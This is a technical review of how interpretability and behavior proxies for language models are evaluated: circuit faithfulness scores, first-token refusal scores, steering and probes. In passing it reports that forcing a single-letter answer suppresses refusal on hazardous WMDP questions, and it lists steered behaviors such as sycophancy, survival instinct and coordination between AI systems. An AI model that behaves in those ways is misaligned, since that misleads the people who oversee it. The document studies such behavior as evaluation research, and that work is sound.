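Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods, fixed several of these choices in advance. Each prompt comes with assigned counterfactual prompts, which supply the replacement activations. The faithfulness formula also has a baseline:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)).

Here m is the logit difference between the right answers to the original and counterfactual prompts, and the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. If m is 4 for the model, 2 for the circuit and −4 for the empty circuit, f is 0.75. Without subtracting the empty circuit's m, the same circuit would score 0.5.

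Larger circuits usually reproduce the model better, so the benchmark measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them. It then computes the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is the area under the curve of f against size, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), which is the area between that curve and 1. Higher CPR is better, while the best CMD is 0, so a circuit with f = 1.5 improves CPR but worsens CMD. CPR is suited to finding components that help with the task, and CMD to explaining everything the model does on the task, including what makes its answers worse.

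On IOI in GPT-2 small, randomly chosen circuits had a CMD of 0.75, compared with 0.02 for circuits found by exact patching of every edge and 0.03 for those found by EAP-IG, a gradient-based approximation that needs much less compute. In another test, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to solve IOI with a known circuit and checked how well each method ranked the true edges. Here exact patching had an AUROC of only 0.28, below the 0.44 of random scores, while the best method reached 0.81. They suggest that exact patching may have done poorly because it tests each edge separately and because, being slow, it was run on fewer examples.

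CMD can be near zero even when the model often answers incorrectly. Llama-3.1 8B completed only 69 percent of the IOI prompts correctly under greedy decoding, yet the best circuit-finding method for it had a CMD that rounds to 0.00. The circuits that method found reproduced the model's gap between two names, whether or not the model would write either of them. If m is an average over prompts, the circuit that scored 9 and −1 would also have a perfect f of 1.

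An area can also hide differences between the circuit sizes it covers. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compared GPT-2 small after ordinary further training with a version trained to resist adversarial changes to its inputs. Both models solved IOI almost perfectly.

| Faithfulness required | Edges, ordinary version | Edges, robust version |
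|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The area under the faithfulness curve was 0.87 for the ordinary version and 0.60 for the robust one, which suggests that the ordinary version has the more compact circuit. But at 90 or 95 percent faithfulness, the robust version needs far fewer edges. Elimadi regards subgraphs below 85 percent as too unfaithful to count as circuits, so by that standard, comparing the areas leads to the wrong conclusion about which version has the more compact circuit.

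### Worst cases and the model's mistakes

Miller and colleagues encouraged researchers to report the worst case as well as the average. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this for three published circuits in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. Besides IOI, they tested Docstring, in which a small model names the next parameter in the description of a Python function, and Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts and computed the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's for all million pairs.

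| Task | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The IOI prompts on which the circuit did worst often involved a "kiss" or a "necklace". uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Their prompts used only eight objects, so other objects could cause similar failures. In seven of the ten worst Docstring cases, the replacement activations came from the same corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file". These activations skewed the circuit's predictions toward that prompt's parameters.

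Their test was harder than the usual one because it could change both the object and the place between the clean and corrupted prompts, which the original IOI data kept the same. Even in the ten Greater-Than cases with the largest KL divergence, the circuit's top answer matched the model's. In most of these cases, the clean prompt had a late year, such as one ending in 94, which leaves few valid completions, and the corrupted prompt had a year ending in 01.

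They also worked out how many samples a claim about the tail requires. The largest of 59 independent scores has a 95 percent chance of being at least as high as the true 95th percentile, because the chance that all 59 fall below it is 0.95^59, or about 5 percent. By their method, bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9 percent confidence takes about 31,000 samples, but sampling can't bound the score of the worst prompt.

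*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee by searching for circuits whose output provably stays within a set tolerance of the model's for every input in a continuous region, such as all small perturbations of a few chosen inputs. The proof holds for one fixed set of replacement activations and does not cover inputs outside the region.

An average over prompts can also hide whether a circuit explains the model's mistakes. If a model answers 95 of 100 prompts correctly, a circuit that always gives the right answer agrees with it 95 percent of the time but reproduces none of its five errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore measures agreement separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. The answer is the highest-scoring token from a fixed list of candidates. This measure is therefore closer to behavior than logit difference,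 but it doesn't test free generation.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits, and for that purpose a score only has to rank them correctly. Geng and colleagues tested whether it does by comparing circuits of equal size, giving each circuit two numbers.

- F is the negative of the average KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's on 100 validation prompts. Higher is better.
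- Q is the share of answers that match the full model's on 100 other prompts, including its mistakes. For Greater-Than, they counted valid year endings instead.

If B is the circuit with the better Q and W the one with the worse Q, the score misranks the pair when

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

They always computed Q with activations resampled from other prompts, even when they computed F with zeros or averages.

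The first test used circuits that other researchers had found by hand, with some of their components replaced by components from outside the circuit. It involved no search algorithm, so any misranking had to come from the scoring. On Greater-Than, F misranked 4.4 percent of pairs of edited circuits when it used resampled activations and 53.4 percent when it used zeros. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher F was worse by an average of 1.2 percentage points under resampling and 25.5 under zeros.

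Replacing activations with zeros wasn't always the worst choice. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with edited versions of it, F misranked 33.9 percent of pairs using averaged activations and 3.9 percent using zeros.

They then ran four automated methods on four language-model tasks: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and acronym completion. They ran each method 30 times per task with different random seeds and compared the distinct circuits it returned. The deficits in the table are averages over misranked pairs, in percentage points of Q.

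| Method | How it chooses edges | Misranked, resampling | Deficit | Misranked, zeros | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Estimates their effects from gradients | 15.9% | 1.82 | 44.1% | 4.07 |
| EAP-IG | Does the same with gradients from several steps | 24.4% | 1.10 | 37.6% | 1.44 |
| ACDC | Removes them in turn by patching | 20.6% | 0.87 | 39.9% | 1.40 |
| Edge-SP | Trains a mask over them | 13.2% | 1.96 | 42.9% | 11.75 |

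(For acronyms, the methods chose whole attention heads.)

Geng and colleagues attribute misleading scores to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit normally take input from components outside it. Ablation replaces those inputs, and a circuit may score well because the replacements disrupt it less, even though it reproduces the model's answers less well.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that F misranked on both the validation and held-out prompts and whose Q differed by at least 0.5 points. For each prompt, they saved the full model's activations and put some of them back on connections that the circuits leave out, without changing the circuits themselves. They tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair, looking for one that made F rank the two circuits correctly on the validation prompts, and then checked whether the same set worked on the held-out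 prompts.

This reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that had used resampled activations. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 percent of the eligible groups of connections (typically 17 connections leading into a single component) was enough.

### Testing the misranking argument

Many of the differences behind these rates are tiny. Under resampling, F misranked 959 of the 5,316 pairs of discovered circuits in the four language-model tasks, or 18 percent, but the median deficit was only 0.67 points. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 held-out prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so on tasks with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. With 100 independent prompts, an agreement rate near 95 percent has a standard error of about 2 points. Comparing two circuits on the same prompts cancels some of that noise, but another 100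 prompts could easily reverse many of these rankings.

Under resampling, only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a deficit of at least 5 points, or 0.7 percent of all pairs compared. When zeros were used instead, 506 pairs did, or 9.5 percent. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that frequent reversals don't always mean large losses, so they report the deficits. Their evidence for large losses under resampling is stronger for the edited circuits, where 333 of 2,879 misranked pairs in the same four tasks had a deficit of at least 5 points. But random editing produces some badly damaged circuits that a researcher would be unlikely to consider.

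KL and answer agreement also measure different things. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.90 and 0.10. The first has a KL divergence below 0.001 but the wrong top answer, while the second has a KL divergence of 0.49 and the right top answer. By the definition above, KL misranks this pair. But when sampling at temperature 1, the full model writes "Mary" 51% of the time, and the first circuit comes far closer to that rate. Ranking it higher is therefore an error only if the claim is about greedy answers.

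Geng and colleagues accept that the two measures don't have to agree, but wanted to know whether the difference leads researchers to choose substantially worse circuits in practice. They also note that the problem isn't limited to KL, since under resampling, logit difference misranked 16.4 percent of the same pairs and probability difference misranked 17.6 percent.

A more basic objection is that Q also comes from an ablated model, so if ablation distorts what a circuit does, it can distort Q as well as F. Some substitution is unavoidable, because a circuit can't run without inputs from the rest of the model, but resampling isn't the only option. The rise from 4.4 to 53.4 percent on Greater-Than therefore comes from comparing a zero-ablation score with a behavioral test that uses resampling. Miller and colleagues would say the two ablations define different tasks. A researcher who used zeros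 to find the part of the model that detects that a year is needed might not accept resampled answers as the standard.

Geng and colleagues defend Q by noting that the published IOI circuit scores 99 percent, and that ten circuits known from how their models were built score between 97 and 100 percent. Q also tends to fall as they replace more of a circuit's edges, reaching 48 percent for IOI when three-quarters are replaced. These results are good evidence that Q detects damage to a working circuit. They are less reassuring for Docstring, where the published circuit matches only 34 percent of the model's answers and the better of two circuits may still miss most of them. Geng and colleagues also concede that a circuit can match every answer without being the real mechanism, so they claim only that Q ranks circuits by how well they reproduce the model's behavior.

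The restoration result of 96 out of 100 is hard to interpret because, with 50 attempts per case, some sets of connections might reverse a ranking by chance. The check on held-out prompts makes it unlikely that a set worked only for the validation prompts, and counting only the first successful set at each level of restoration still gives 95 cases. But Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. A useful control would be to run the same search on pairs that F had ranked correctly, looking for sets that make the ranking wrong. If most of those rankings also reversed, the result would show that rankings are fragile in general, not that restoring the model's activations corrects them.

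They call the restoration a diagnostic and don't propose it as a new score, partly because the restored activations may give a circuit information it wouldn't compute by itself. They think isolating a circuit without distorting its inputs is still an open problem.

For tasks with one-token answers, the forward pass that gives the KL divergence also gives the circuit's top answer, so the proxy saves no compute over counting how often that answer matches the model's. Researchers choosing between finished circuits can compare agreement directly, on enough prompts to tell a gap of one or two percentage points from noise, and read the prompts where a circuit and the model disagree. Methods that search for circuits with gradients still need a smooth score such as KL.

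## Checking next-token scores against generated text

When an answer is one token long, researchers can count matching answers without extra computation. Refusals, flattery and invented facts usually take many tokens to express, so researchers need to check a next-token score for these behaviors against generated responses before relying on it. They only need to generate and grade a sample of responses for this check. If the score agrees with the grades, researchers can use it in searches that would be impractical to run on full responses.

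### The procedure

For a refusal score, the check has six steps.

1. Sample full responses, using the kind of prompts and the decoding rule that the claim is about. The sample should include harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.
2. Label each response by a written rubric, without showing the raters the score. The rubric has to settle awkward cases, such as a response that refuses half of a request.
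3. Have two raters label some of the same responses and measure how often they agree.
4. Compare the score with the labels. AUROC shows how well the score ranks refusals above answers. Coverage is the share of refusals that the proxy counts as refusals, and it needs to be reported with the share of answers that the proxy wrongly counts.
5. Choose a threshold on one part of the data and report its errors on another part.
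6. Repeat the comparison within subgroups, such as harmful and harmless prompts, direct and indirect refusals, and the model before and after an intervention.

Raw agreement can look high when one label is much more common than the other. If two raters each label 95 percent of responses as answers, they will agree on 90.5 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

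A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce.

A proxy can also have a high AUROC but low coverage, or the reverse. A score that ranks every refusal above every answer has an AUROC of 1, but it covers no refusals if the threshold is set too high. A proxy that counts every response as a refusal has full coverage but doesn't distinguish refusals from answers.

The check needs enough labels to estimate coverage in each subgroup. With 100 labeled refusals, a coverage estimate of 90 percent has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If only 20 of them are indirect refusals, the standard error for that group is about 7 points at the same coverage.

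### Scoring the first token of a refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used a first-token score alongside scores based on full responses. They consider generating and assessing a full response the most accurate way to detect a refusal, but an expensive one. For each family of models, they therefore listed the tokens that usually begin its refusals. For Gemma and Llama models the list was just "I", as in "I cannot". For Qwen models it also included "As", from "As an AI". The score adds up the probabilities of the listed tokens and takes the log-odds:

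score = log(P / (1 − P)), where P = Σ p(t) over the listed tokens.

A score of 0 means that the listed tokens together have half the probability. This is a natural threshold, but the greedy answer doesn't change there. If "I" is the only listed token and has a probability of 0.4, and no other token has more than 0.2, the score is −0.4 and greedy decoding still picks "I".

Arditi and colleagues used this score where speed mattered most, to compare many candidate interventions on small validation sets and to drop harmful prompts that scored below 0 and harmless ones that scored above 0. For their main results, they had the models write up to 512 tokens under greedy decoding and scored each response in two ways. They checked whether it contained any of twelve stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and they scored it with Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content. They used both because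 the two scores can disagree, as in these cases from their paper.

| Response | Stock phrase? | Harmful content? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a user who asks for proof that the Earth is flat | No | No |
| Gives a "bomb" recipe based on baking soda and citric acid | No | No |
| Opens with "As an AI language model, I cannot", then gives harmful help | Yes | Yes |

The first-token score is unreliable for two of these cases. The flat-Earth response, from a Llama 3 model, began "I'm happy to help!", and the score treats the first token, "I", as a sign of refusal. In the last case, a score that includes "As" among its refusal tokens would count a harmful answer as a refusal.

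Arditi and colleagues support the first-token score by showing that it separates harmful from harmless instructions in Gemma 2B. This is encouraging, but the test compares the score with the type of prompt rather than with what the model wrote. The difference matters for any model that answers a good share of harmful requests.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) compared opening tokens with written responses. They took 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from the WMDP benchmark, removed the answer options, and reworded the questions where necessary. They then sampled eight or ten responses to each question at temperature 0.7. The last row of the table can be derived from the other rows.

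| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening tokens taken as refusal | "I" | "I" or "As" |
| Responses labeled as refusals | 3,713 of 36,680 | 375 of 29,344 |
| Refusals that open this way | 99.5% | 94.4% |
| Other responses that open this way | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Responses opening this way that are refusals | 87% | 60% |

The tokens look like excellent proxies for both models in every row except the last. Qwen3-8B rarely refused, so the false alarms made up a large share of the responses the tokens flagged. A false-alarm rate of 0.8 percent produced about 230 false alarms, compared with about 350 refusals correctly caught. If a researcher used these tokens to collect examples of Qwen refusing, about two in five wouldn't be refusals.

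The coverage figures are probably too high as well, because Epifantsev and colleagues labeled refusals by matching phrases such as "I cannot" and "I can't", and responses with these phrases tend to begin with "I". The phrase list tested in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* missed 41 of 94 refusals. If phrase matching missed the same share here, and none of the missed refusals began with "I", the true coverage for Llama would be about 56 percent. This is a pessimistic case, but only rubric-based labels could rule it out.

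The low false-alarm rates may not carry over to other prompts either. The prompts tested were technical questions, and 59 percent of Llama's other responses began with "The" or "To". Answers to a request for help with an email may well begin with "I'd be happy to". *My Answer is C* found first-token scores to be a very poor guide to written answers, but it used multiple-choice questions, where the opening of a response is much less useful for predicting which option the model will pick.

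### Scoring "I can't"

Scoring a longer phrase avoids confusing "I can't" with "I'm happy to help", which both start with "I". The phrase's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, as with the multi-digit numbers read from charts. However, scoring "I can't" misses refusals that open with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses this score for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, adding together the probabilities for two styles of apostrophe. It cites Arditi and colleagues as the precedent, although they scored single tokens.

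The paper's check on the score covers most of the six steps. The researchers generated full responses to 5,500 harmful and 5,500 harmless prompts. A language model and human reviewers labeled the responses using a shared rubric with four types of refusal and five types of compliance. On 100 responses, the human and language model labels agreed with a kappa of 0.934. If both labeled about a third of the responses as refusals, they agreed on roughly 97 of the 100. The tested model refused 3,516 of the 11,000 prompts, including 62.7 percent of the harmful ones and 1.2 percent of the harmless ones.

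"I can't" accounted for about 88 percent of the refusals, and the remaining roughly 420 took other forms. On a sample with equal numbers of refusals and answers, the score's AUROC was 0.764.

An AUROC of 0.764 is well above chance, but a score based only on whether the prompt is harmful might do better. In the full set of responses, about 98 percent of the refusals were to harmful prompts and about 73 percent of the answers were to harmless ones. Scoring every harmful prompt 1 and every harmless one 0 would give an AUROC equal to the average of those two shares, or 0.85, without using any information from the model. If the balanced sample had the same mix of prompts, the "I can't" score ranked responses less well than this one would. Computing AUROC separately for harmful prompts would show whether the "I can't" score separates those the model refuses from those it answers.

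The paper's thresholds are also hard to reconcile with the 88 percent coverage. The researchers trained a regression to predict the "I can't" score from SAE features, then chose the cutoff that best separated refusals from answers. For two of the three main prompt sets, the cutoff was close to −28, which corresponds to a probability below one in a trillion. The paper attributes this to low refusal scores even on prompts the model refuses. But a model that opens most of its refusals with "I can't" should assign the phrase a substantial probability on many of the prompts it refuses.

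The cutoffs apply to the regression's predictions, not to the measured scores, so the two don't have to match. Still, the same paper reports an average probability of 0.631 for "I can't" on harmful prompts, which requires a probability above 0.1 on at least 59 percent of them. A plot of the measured scores for refused and answered prompts would show which figures to rely on. Without that plot, there is no good basis for reusing −28 as a threshold for the score itself.

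The researchers tested their cutoffs on held-out prompts, and the results show why accuracy needs a baseline. On the mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts, the regression classified 69.6 percent of responses correctly, but always guessing "answered" would have scored 68.0 percent. On a set of harmful prompts with equal numbers of refusals and answers, it scored lower, at 63.9 percent, but the baseline was only 50 percent.

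### When training changes the wording

A proxy that works on the original model may mislead after an intervention. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 answers to harmless ones. They scored 5,000 prompts by the probability of "I can't" and had a language model judge the first 30 tokens of the responses to 200 of those prompts. The figures for harmless prompts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

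| | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Average p("I can't"), harmful prompts | 63% | 98% |
| Average p("I can't"), harmless prompts | 1% | 30% |
| Judged refusals, harmful prompts | 74% | 97% |
| Judged refusals, harmless prompts | 4% | 38% |
| Overall correctness by token score | 81.2% | 84.3% |
| Overall accuracy by judge | 85.0% | 79.5% |

Fine-tuning improved the model according to the token score but made it worse according to the judge, because fine-tuning added more refusals of harmless requests than of harmful ones.

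Part of the reason may be that the researchers had added "I can't provide this." to the start of every refusal in the training data so that the data would match their score. Training therefore directly raised the probability of the phrase they measured. If the original model had already been refusing some requests in other words, switching to "I can't" would count as a gain on those requests.

The evidence for a reversal isn't conclusive. The judge's labels cover only 200 prompts, so a gap of 5.5 points is 11 responses, and they depend on guesses about how each response would continue after 30 tokens. The two measures also agreed that the best of three fine-tuned models was one trained without 34 refusals that human reviewers had flagged. But they disagreed on the comparison that matters most to a developer, between the original model and the fine-tuned one. A researcher making a claim about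 the effect of training should label responses from both.

### What happens when the model has to answer with a letter

Many evaluations avoid grading text by asking the model to choose a lettered option. For refusal, this format changes the behavior it is meant to measure. Epifantsev and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B the WMDP questions with their four options and told them to output only the letter of the correct answer. They counted a refusal whenever the most likely token wasn't A, B, C or D. By this measure, the models almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused in open-ended form. They also chose the correct option about as often on those questions as on ones they never refused. A high multiple-choice score therefore shows that a model knows the hazardous answer, but not that it would give it to a user who asked.

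The instruction to reply with a letter seems to matter more than the answer options. Epifantsev and colleagues tested this on 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. With the options but no instruction about format, the probability of "I" as the first token was about 0.5. Adding the instruction cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. A sentence that only told the model it was answering a multiple-choice question left the probability of "I" between 0.34 and 0.52. The result held for three wordings of the instruction and for placement in either the system prompt or the user's message.

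Epifantsev and colleagues also looked for a mechanism by ablating the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. This lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65 and raised that of "I" from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing ten random heads from the same layers changed little. They interpret the rise in "I" as refusal re-emerging, but they had checked the meaning of "I" only in ordinary responses to open-ended questions. The ablated model might instead be starting "I think the answer is B". Letting it continue past "I" would show which is happening and take little extra compute. In Qwen3-8B, the same kind of ablation didn't bring "I" back.

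### Steering with two options and with free text

Research on steering often uses a two-option score. Each test item offers one answer that shows a behavior and one that doesn't, and the researcher compares the logits of the two. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines the score for each item as

p = exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋)),

where z₊ is the logit of the answer that shows the behavior and z₋ the logit of the other. This is logit difference rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so it also ignores every token outside the pair.

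Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviors: sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), refusal, hallucination, acceptance of correction, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Raj computed the steering directions with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages the difference in activations between pairs of answers that do and don't show a behavior. Raj used validation items to choose the layer and strength of each intervention, while limiting the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks, then tested these settings unchanged on new items.

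The two-option results were nearly the same on held-out items. Across 109 interventions, the rank correlation between the validation and held-out effects was 0.945, and the average effect was 0.125 on validation items and 0.124 on held-out ones. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect, so the result depended on the learned direction. But the held-out items had the same format as the validation items, so the correlation shows that Raj didn't overfit the choice of layer and strength to particular questions, not that the score predicts what a steered model writes.

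Raj tested that separately for three of the seven behaviors, with 24 open-ended prompts for each. Every model answered each prompt three times, once steered away from the behavior, once unsteered, and once steered toward it. A language model then rated the behavior in each response from 0 to 4, without being told which condition the response came from.

| Behavior | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered toward |
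|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy rose when Raj steered toward it and fell when Raj steered against it. Refusal fell when Raj steered against it but didn't rise when Raj steered toward it. Hallucination rose by about the same amount in both cases, so the steering direction no longer predicted the change.

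The hallucination interventions did transfer to new questions when the format stayed the same. On 150 two-option items from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, seven of eight combinations of model and direction had the intended effect. This suggests that switching from choosing an answer to writing one was a bigger obstacle than switching questions, although the open-ended prompts were different questions too.

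One possible explanation is that steering in either direction made the models less accurate in general, which a judge would rate as more hallucination. Steering lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by an average of 10 points, although that average covers all seven behaviors, not just hallucination. Steering also acts on every token the model writes in free text, so it can do more damage there than when the model picks one letter. Having the judge rate responses steered with random directions of the same size would be a good test of this explanation. Raj compared CAA with random directions only on the two-option score.

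Llama 3.1 kept writing past 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when steered away from refusal, and on 5 of 24 when steered toward hallucination. Raj excluded these prompts for that model, along with their other two responses, so the ratings cover only cases in which the steered model finished its answer. Raj also did not check the judge's ratings against human ratings, which is step 3 of the procedure. Random rating errors could hide a small rise in refusal, but they are unlikely to create the clear ordering for sycophancy.

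The two-option format has an extra weakness for refusal, because the model has to pick the letter of an answer that refuses, which is different from refusing. Given what Epifantsev and colleagues found about forced letters, it isn't surprising that steering the choice of letter has limited effects on whether the model refuses.

### Choosing a steering method by its two-option score

A proxy might identify the best method even if it doesn't predict the size of an effect. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) compared four ways of computing a steering direction for Llama-2-7B-Chat: the average activation difference that CAA uses, the main axis of variation among those differences, the main axis of variation among the activations themselves, and the weights of a classifier. On multiple-choice items, CAA was best for all seven behaviors tested. When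 GPT-4 rated free-text answers, CAA was best for four behaviors and second to the classifier for the other three.

So the choice of method largely carried over from multiple-choice scores to generated text. A researcher who picked CAA from the multiple-choice results would never have done worse than second on generated text, though second could be far behind first. For corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, the classifier's direction changed the free-text rating by 7.58 points on a 10-point scale, while CAA's changed it by 2.28.

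The multiple-choice results poorly predicted which behaviors would change most in free text. For refusal, CAA moved the average probability of the target answer from 23 percent when steering away to 88 percent when steering toward, the largest gap of the seven behaviors, but its effect on the free-text rating was only 0.4 points. One-boxing, a preference about how to act in a decision puzzle called Newcomb's problem, had the smallest multiple-choice gap but CAA's largest free-text effect, at 2.66 points. Across all seven behaviors, the rank correlation between the two gaps is −0.46. With so few behaviors, that could easily be chance, but it doesn't support using one gap to predict the other.

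Im and Li computed new directions for the free-text test from pairs of written answers, so their study, unlike Raj's, doesn't test whether a single intervention transfers between formats. They also tuned the steering strength for multiple choice but fixed it for free text. These differences could explain some of the mismatch in effect sizes.

Their results also show the value of checking subgroups. On items where the unsteered model already preferred the target answer, steering toward that answer with CAA made it less likely for all seven behaviors, by between 7 and 53 percentage points. The overall average still rose because gains on the other items outweighed these losses. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) notes similar findings in earlier work, where steering helped on average but had no effect or the opposite effect on some inputs.

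### Predicting whether steering will work

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses a next-token score to predict whether a concept can be steered. Billa applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, a method called the logit lens, to find the token that ranks highest at that layer. The score is the share of prompts on which that token is the correct answer, taken from the layer where the share is highest. It is used to predict how much steering can raise the probability of a target token, such as "Asia" on prompts where the answer is "Europe".

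In each of five models, the rank correlation between the score and the steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 over 23 or 24 pairs of categories. This is partly because some concepts score near zero and don't respond to steering. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 or higher in three models, but only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, which had 9 and 12 such concepts. One exception is the pair "even" and "odd" in Gemma-2-2B, which scored 0.27, well above Billa's cutoff for viable steering, even though steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01.

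This is strong evidence that one next-token measure can predict another, at least in some models. It is weaker evidence about written responses, because the steering effect is itself the probability of a single token. Billa provides a few demonstrations with free text. Steering at the layer chosen using the score made Gemma-2-2B continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at the middle layer left the text unchanged. In a separate demonstration on refusal, moderate steering changed Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's responses as intended, but stronger steering made the model repeat itself, a failure that can't be detected from the probability of the first token.

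## Deciding what probe accuracy shows

Probe accuracy is a less direct measure of behavior than a next-token score. High accuracy means that the model's activations contain information correlated with the label, such as whether the model will refuse or whether its answer is right. But the accuracy could come from the probe's capacity to learn, from the words in the prompt, or from another property that usually occurs with the label. A researcher needs to rule out these explanations before using a probe's accuracy as evidence about the model.

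### Training and scoring a probe

Training a linear probe for refusal takes four steps.

1. Run the model on a set of prompts and label each prompt by whether the model refused.
2. For each prompt, save the residual stream at one layer and one token position as a vector h.
3. On part of the data, find the weights w and the constant b that best predict the labels through p(refusal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).
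4. Compute accuracy or AUROC on the remaining prompts.

A more flexible probe replaces the weighted sum w·h + b with a small neural network.

A probe's score can depend heavily on which token it reads. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, predicted whether Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers to trivia questions were correct. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. Researchers should choose the layer and position, like a threshold, on data that isn't used for the reported score. The test prompts also have to differ enough from the training prompts. If one wording of a phishing request is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe can succeed by recognizing the request.

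### Control tasks

A flexible probe can learn a task that the model never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Then they gave each distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45, so that every "dog" might count as a verb. ELMo had no reason to learn these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. Their measure is

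selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

(The last two random-tag figures follow from the accuracy and selectivity.)

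The probe can score 92.8 percent on random tags without ELMo representing them, because it can identify words from the activations and has enough capacity to memorize a tag for each. It could have learned the real tags the same way, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on them is weak evidence that ELMo represents them. The linear probe is almost as accurate but memorizes much less, so its result is more informative. Hewitt and Liang also found that shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

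Later papers disputed the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that trains a prompt instead of a classifier. The probe scored 74.48 percent on random tags, making it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores probes by how many bits are needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help, which penalizes a probe that needs a complicated rule or many examples.

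Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. This goes too far for most claims about behavior, because a control task tests only for memorization. A refusal probe that had only learned to detect violent words could also be highly selective.

Random labels are less useful when each example is a whole prompt. If every prompt appears once and has its own random label, memorizing the training labels doesn't help with new prompts, so even a very flexible probe will score at chance. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, to predict DeepSeek-R1's final multiple-choice answer from its reasoning. The probe scored 87.98 percent with real labels and 28.24 percent with random ones; chance is 25 percent with four options. If each question had its own random label, the score with random labels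 rules out errors such as test data leaking into training, but doesn't measure the probe's capacity. A linear probe scored only 31.85 percent with the real labels. The paper attributes this to the information being present only at certain tokens.

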